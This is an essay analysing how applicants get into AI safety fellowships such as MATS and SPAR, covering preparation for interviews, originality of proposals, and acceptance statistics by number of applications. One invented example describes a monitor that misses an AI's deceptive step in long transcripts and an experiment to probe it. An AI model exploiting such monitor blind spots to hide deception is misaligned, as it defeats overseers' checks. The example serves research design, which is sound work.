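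Two people who got into MATS think they read too much. The mathematician who joined OpenAI's stream in Autumn 2026 spent about ten hours preparing for one 25-minute interview, including time on the interviewer's past papers, which never came up. In *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* (2024), the applicant who had twelve interviews for Summer 2024 describes studying each mentor's papers as if there would be a quiz on the details. But mentors mostly asked for ideas about a question they planned to research, then pushed the applicant to make those ideas more concrete. None asked why the applicant wanted to join their stream.

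Some of those mentors had also moved on to topics unrelated to their published work. According to MATS, Neel Nanda, for example, has become more pessimistic since mid-2024 about ambitious mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a model completely. He now does less basic science and more work on models' high-level behavior and on practical uses such as monitoring. In his August 2025 call for applicants, he warned that it is easy to waste effort on sparse autoencoders (tools that break a model's internal activity into more readable parts) when a simpler method would do. An applicant who modeled their problem on his older papers could spend 12 hours on work that now interests him less.

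A posted project can also differ from the mentor's wider agenda. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (2026), Garg describes reading mentor pages "project after project" during several months of mostly unsuccessful applications. Garg thinks a posted project can reveal a senior researcher's agenda but is more like a bet than part of a settled plan. If so, an applicant may learn little about the project from the mentor's papers.

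Reading can still be useful in other ways. *Honest take on AI safety programs* calls the reading for mentors' questions extremely rewarding, although almost every program rejected its author. The reading led to two workshop papers. One applied a SPAR mentor's technique to models' written reasoning, an idea the mentor had suggested in a work test before rejecting the applicant. The other grew out of a paper the applicant had read for MARS, another mentored fellowship. *Python & Fellowship Tests* is by someone who wrote essays about papers for six programs, disliked nearly all of it, and concluded that pure research probably wasn't for them. They stopped applying for the time being.

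These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The two MATS applicants regret memorizing papers for interviews, but they don't regret reading enough to write a good answer. The 2024 applicant still recommends reading mentors' past work and found it useful to learn the basics of adversarial robustness and cloud computing governance. The OpenAI interview began with a presentation on a paper the applicant had received the day before, and preparing it helped. The applicant was less ready for questions about their own essay.

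Tailoring applications to several mentors takes a lot of time, though. *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety*, by a MATS fellow whom several programs had rejected first, points out that spending 20 minutes on each of ten mentors takes more than three hours before the applicant has written anything. MATS told Autumn 2026 applicants that a strong answer typically takes 45 to 90 minutes. Reading three papers closely for each of five streams could easily take longer than writing the answers. For interviews, mentors could remove most of the guesswork by telling candidates what to read, as some did in Summer 2024.

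### Whether to propose an original idea

The mathematician advises applicants to pick a topic that others won't. They wrote one of their essays for Anthropic's stream about natural language autoencoders, which many researchers were discussing at the time, and think this made it harder to stand out. They also advise against proposing a follow-up that a paper itself suggests, because it shows no original thought. They call these tips speculative. Anthropic's stream rejected them, but so did seven others, and they don't know whether the topic contributed to Anthropic's rejection.

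Originality is less useful to mentors such as Marius Hobbhahn who already have a plan. Another MATS mentor wanted either collaborators on existing projects or people who would start new ones close to the mentor's thinking, and warned that applicants who planned to develop their own ideas from scratch should probably look elsewhere.

But a mentor who has fixed the question may still want to see how an applicant comes up with ideas about it, as most often happened in the 2024 applicant's interviews. Similarly, in MATS's Autumn 2026 research-taste test, applicants read about a fictional AI-related scenario, suggested hypotheses and decided which to follow up first. They could do well by reasoning carefully about somebody else's problem.

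A fellow may also end up doing a different project from the one they proposed. According to MATS's *Winter 2026* page, fellows traditionally submit a research plan midway through the program.

Applicants can therefore most safely be original in the design of the experiment. In an invented example, a paper finds that a monitor misses more deception in long transcripts and suggests tests on larger models. An applicant who proposes those tests shows only that they read the paper's suggestions. They could instead ask whether length itself is the problem or whether the monitor misses an early deceptive step because of the text that follows it. To find out, they could put the same step near the beginning of some transcripts and near the end of others, keeping the length the same. This experiment would be a new idea that still addresses the mentor's question.

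A mentor who posts a project idea wants someone to work on it now, which isn't necessarily true of an idea at the end of a paper. Applicants don't lose points for originality by choosing one of Neev Parikh's listed projects. They can show original thinking in how they would deal with the first difficulty in the project.

No program seems to have published data on whether original proposals do better. MATS could find out by having people grade past applicants' stream answers for originality and for closeness to the posting, then comparing the grades with mentors' rankings. The results would probably differ from stream to stream.

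### How many mentors to apply to

SPAR tells people to apply to many projects, and its figures for Fall 2025 seem to support this. Of the people who applied to one or two projects, 13% were accepted by at least one mentor, compared with 20% of those who applied to three to five and 33% of those who applied to six to ten.

These rates imply a chance for each application. If a person sends *n* applications, each with the same independent chance of success, and has an overall chance *P* of getting at least one offer, then:

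chance per application = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*n*)

If people in the three groups typically applied to 1.5, 4 and 8 projects, their chances per application were about 9%, 5% and 5%. The first figure may be higher because people who applied to one or two projects chose ones that suited them unusually well. But SPAR gives only ranges for the number of projects, and if everyone in the first group applied to two and everyone in the last group to six, the chance per application would be about 7% in both.

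If each application had a constant 5% chance of success, four applications would give a 19% chance of a place and eight would give 34%, close to SPAR's actual figures. These figures can't show that sending four more applications would raise anyone's chances by about 15 percentage points, because applicants choose how many to send. Those who send eight may be more committed or have skills that more mentors want.

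The applications aren't really independent either, since a weak resume counts against someone with every mentor. Suppose half of all applicants have a 10% chance with each project and the other half have no chance with any. If everyone applied to four projects, 17% of applicants would be accepted by at least one, and if everyone applied to eight, 28% would. The increase would make applying widely look useful for everyone, even though it would help only half of the applicants.

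The pattern is reversed in American medicine. The American Medical Association's *Applying to multiple specialties* cites a survey of 2024–2025 applicants for hospital training posts, in which unsuccessful applicants had applied to more programs than successful ones. The extra applications presumably didn't hurt them. Weaker candidates probably applied more widely because they expected more rejections.

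The MATS figures come from the unsigned May 2026 analysis, which is not on MATS's own site. Its page *Does applying to more streams improve an applicant's chances?* covers the 1,059 people who applied to streams for Summer 2026. The last column below uses the same formula as for SPAR, with the average number of streams in each group.

| Streams applied to | Applicants | Average central score | Ranked by at least one stream | Implied chance per stream |
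|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 219 | 1.29 | 5.5% | 4.0% |
| 3–5 | 246 | 1.37 | 18.7% | 5.2% |
| 6–10 | 292 | 2.07 | 17.5% | 2.4% |
| 11–15 | 142 | 2.32 | 26.8% | 2.5% |
| 16–20 | 78 | 2.67 | 29.5% | 1.9% |
| More than 20 | 82 | 2.51 | 23.2% | 1.0% |

In the page's own data, the number of streams a candidate applied to predicted being ranked more strongly than the central score did. The page concludes the opposite, that the score matters most and that applying widely has only a small effect after adjusting for it, because strong candidates apply to more streams. In the statistical model that includes both, the standardized coefficient is 0.28 for the number of streams and 0.19 for the score. Applying to one standard deviation more streams went with about 32% higher odds of being ranked (e^0.28 ≈ 1.32), compared with 21% for a score one standard deviation higher. For an average applicant, 32%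 higher odds means a chance of about 22% instead of 18%, which may be a small difference.

The table shows the same problem. People who applied to three to five streams had nearly the same average score as those who applied to one or two, but mentors ranked them more than three times as often, so the score can't explain much of that gap.

MATS designed the score for the Empirical track, but the model seems to include people from every track, so it may adjust poorly for ability in the other tracks. Some tracks may also have had few streams to apply to. The page gives no margin of error for either coefficient, so the difference between them could be due to chance.

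The time each application takes is easier to measure. The mathematician's nine stream applications had 14 questions in all and took 20 to 25 hours. They wrote about 1,000 words for a Meta stream they weren't very excited about. They now recommend applying to three to five streams, preferably ones with several mentors, so that each application reaches more people. At their pace, five streams would take 11 to 14 hours. The stream that accepted them was among their top choices, so they probably would have applied to it even with a shorter list.

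Three to five streams also looks reasonable in the table. The largest improvement comes between the first two groups, and people who applied to six to ten streams did no better than those who applied to three to five, despite much higher scores. Rates rise again beyond ten, so five need not be a limit for someone who can write more good answers.

Applying widely makes more sense at SPAR, where an application can take much less work. In Fall 2025, yeedrag spent nine hours applying to five projects, including interviews; two of the projects asked no project questions. yeedrag got a place, but only after SPAR sent a rejection by mistake and the two mentors who had interviewed yeedrag got in touch to ask what had happened. yeedrag's next MATS application took 22 hours, 13 of them on stream answers, and did not lead to an offer. yeedrag recommends applying to about five SPAR projects, including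 some whose mentors aren't famous.

More applications can't make up for a thin research record. After earlier rejections from MATS, the 2024 applicant wondered whether to apply to more mentors next time, but later decided that the bigger problem was probably a lack of exciting AI safety research in their application. A program could test whether the number of applications matters by randomly limiting some applicants to five and others to ten.

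### Whether fit shows in the writing or the experience

The unsigned analysis *Are the composite weights right?* has the most data on this question, mostly on applicants' experience. It tested other discounts for research experience distant from an applicant's chosen streams, and none predicted mentors' choices noticeably better than the discounts in MATS's central score.

Even so, the score left a lot unexplained. When an applicant ranked by at least one stream was compared with one ranked by none, the ranked applicant had the higher score about 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Reweighting the score to fit the results raised this only to 71%. Much of the rest could come from stream answers, interviews and work tests, or from luck.

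Predicting who will do well in the program is harder still. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports that application data explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings. The page describes all three figures as less than 25%, which is wrong for the 34% and 26% figures.

The true figures may be lower than reported because each cohort's comparison included only 55 to 67 fellows. In groups this small, even measures unrelated to the outcome appear to explain some of the variation, on average *k*/(*n* − 1) of it for *k* measures and *n* people. The 8% came from 57 fellows and about five measures, for which chance alone would give 9%. The later cohorts had about nine measures, for which chance would give 14% and 17%.

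Leaving out rejected applicants, on the other hand, lowers the figures, because a measure can't predict much if everyone has a similar score. The analysis also found that mentors tended to rate a fellow as good or bad at everything, which suggests the ratings reflected a general impression more than separate skills.

None of this compares tailored writing with experience. The measures were coding scores, education, familiarity with skills and, in the two later cohorts, reviewers' scores for qualities such as publication record and motivation. Nobody graded the answers to mentors' questions. A low figure therefore shows that resumes and tests predict poorly, but not that good answers would predict better.

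The coding test shows the risk of relying on any single measure of skill. In three cohorts, scores predicted who got in but had almost no relationship with mentors' later ratings. The test also wasn't decisive for individual applicants. yeedrag scored a perfect 600 and got no offer from MATS, while the mathematician got one despite a low score on a different coding test in a later round. yeedrag also received a work test from a mentor they hadn't applied to, who apparently thought they were a good fit. That mentor had no tailored answer to read, so they must have seen something in the rest of the application.

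Some evidence suggests that the writing matters too. In the analysis, applicants whose text scored higher on an AI-text detector did worse, although MATS had no explicit penalty for this. Reviewers may have disliked the prose, or weaker applicants may have used AI more. The mathematician's essay for OpenAI's stream also suggests that writing can matter.

*Stop Applying And Get To Work* argues more forcefully for experience. Its author spent about seven months of 2025 focused on applying to jobs and fellowships, and came to believe that getting better at applying means "optimizing for signaling competence rather than actually being competent." They recommend finding people who already work on an important problem and offering them specific help. A footnote adds that plex, who has run projects in the field, would rather take on someone who had spent a few months trying to build useful things,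 even if those attempts failed.

The author acknowledges that this advice suits people who can afford to work for free. Several commenters couldn't, and others recommended working a few hours a week alongside a job, which would still give an applicant something to show a mentor.

Rejected applicants know little about which part of their application failed, because programs rarely tell them. *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety* complains that rejection letters praise the applicant's profile and hide the reason. It suggests that programs send promising candidates a letter explaining their strengths, their weaknesses and why there was no place for them. Even a sentence on whether the problem was their record or their project answer would help applicants decide what to work on next.

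MATS could test this question using applications it already has. One group of mentors could read only the resumes, and another could read only the stream answers, with names and past work removed. MATS could then compare each group's rankings with how well the admitted fellows did.
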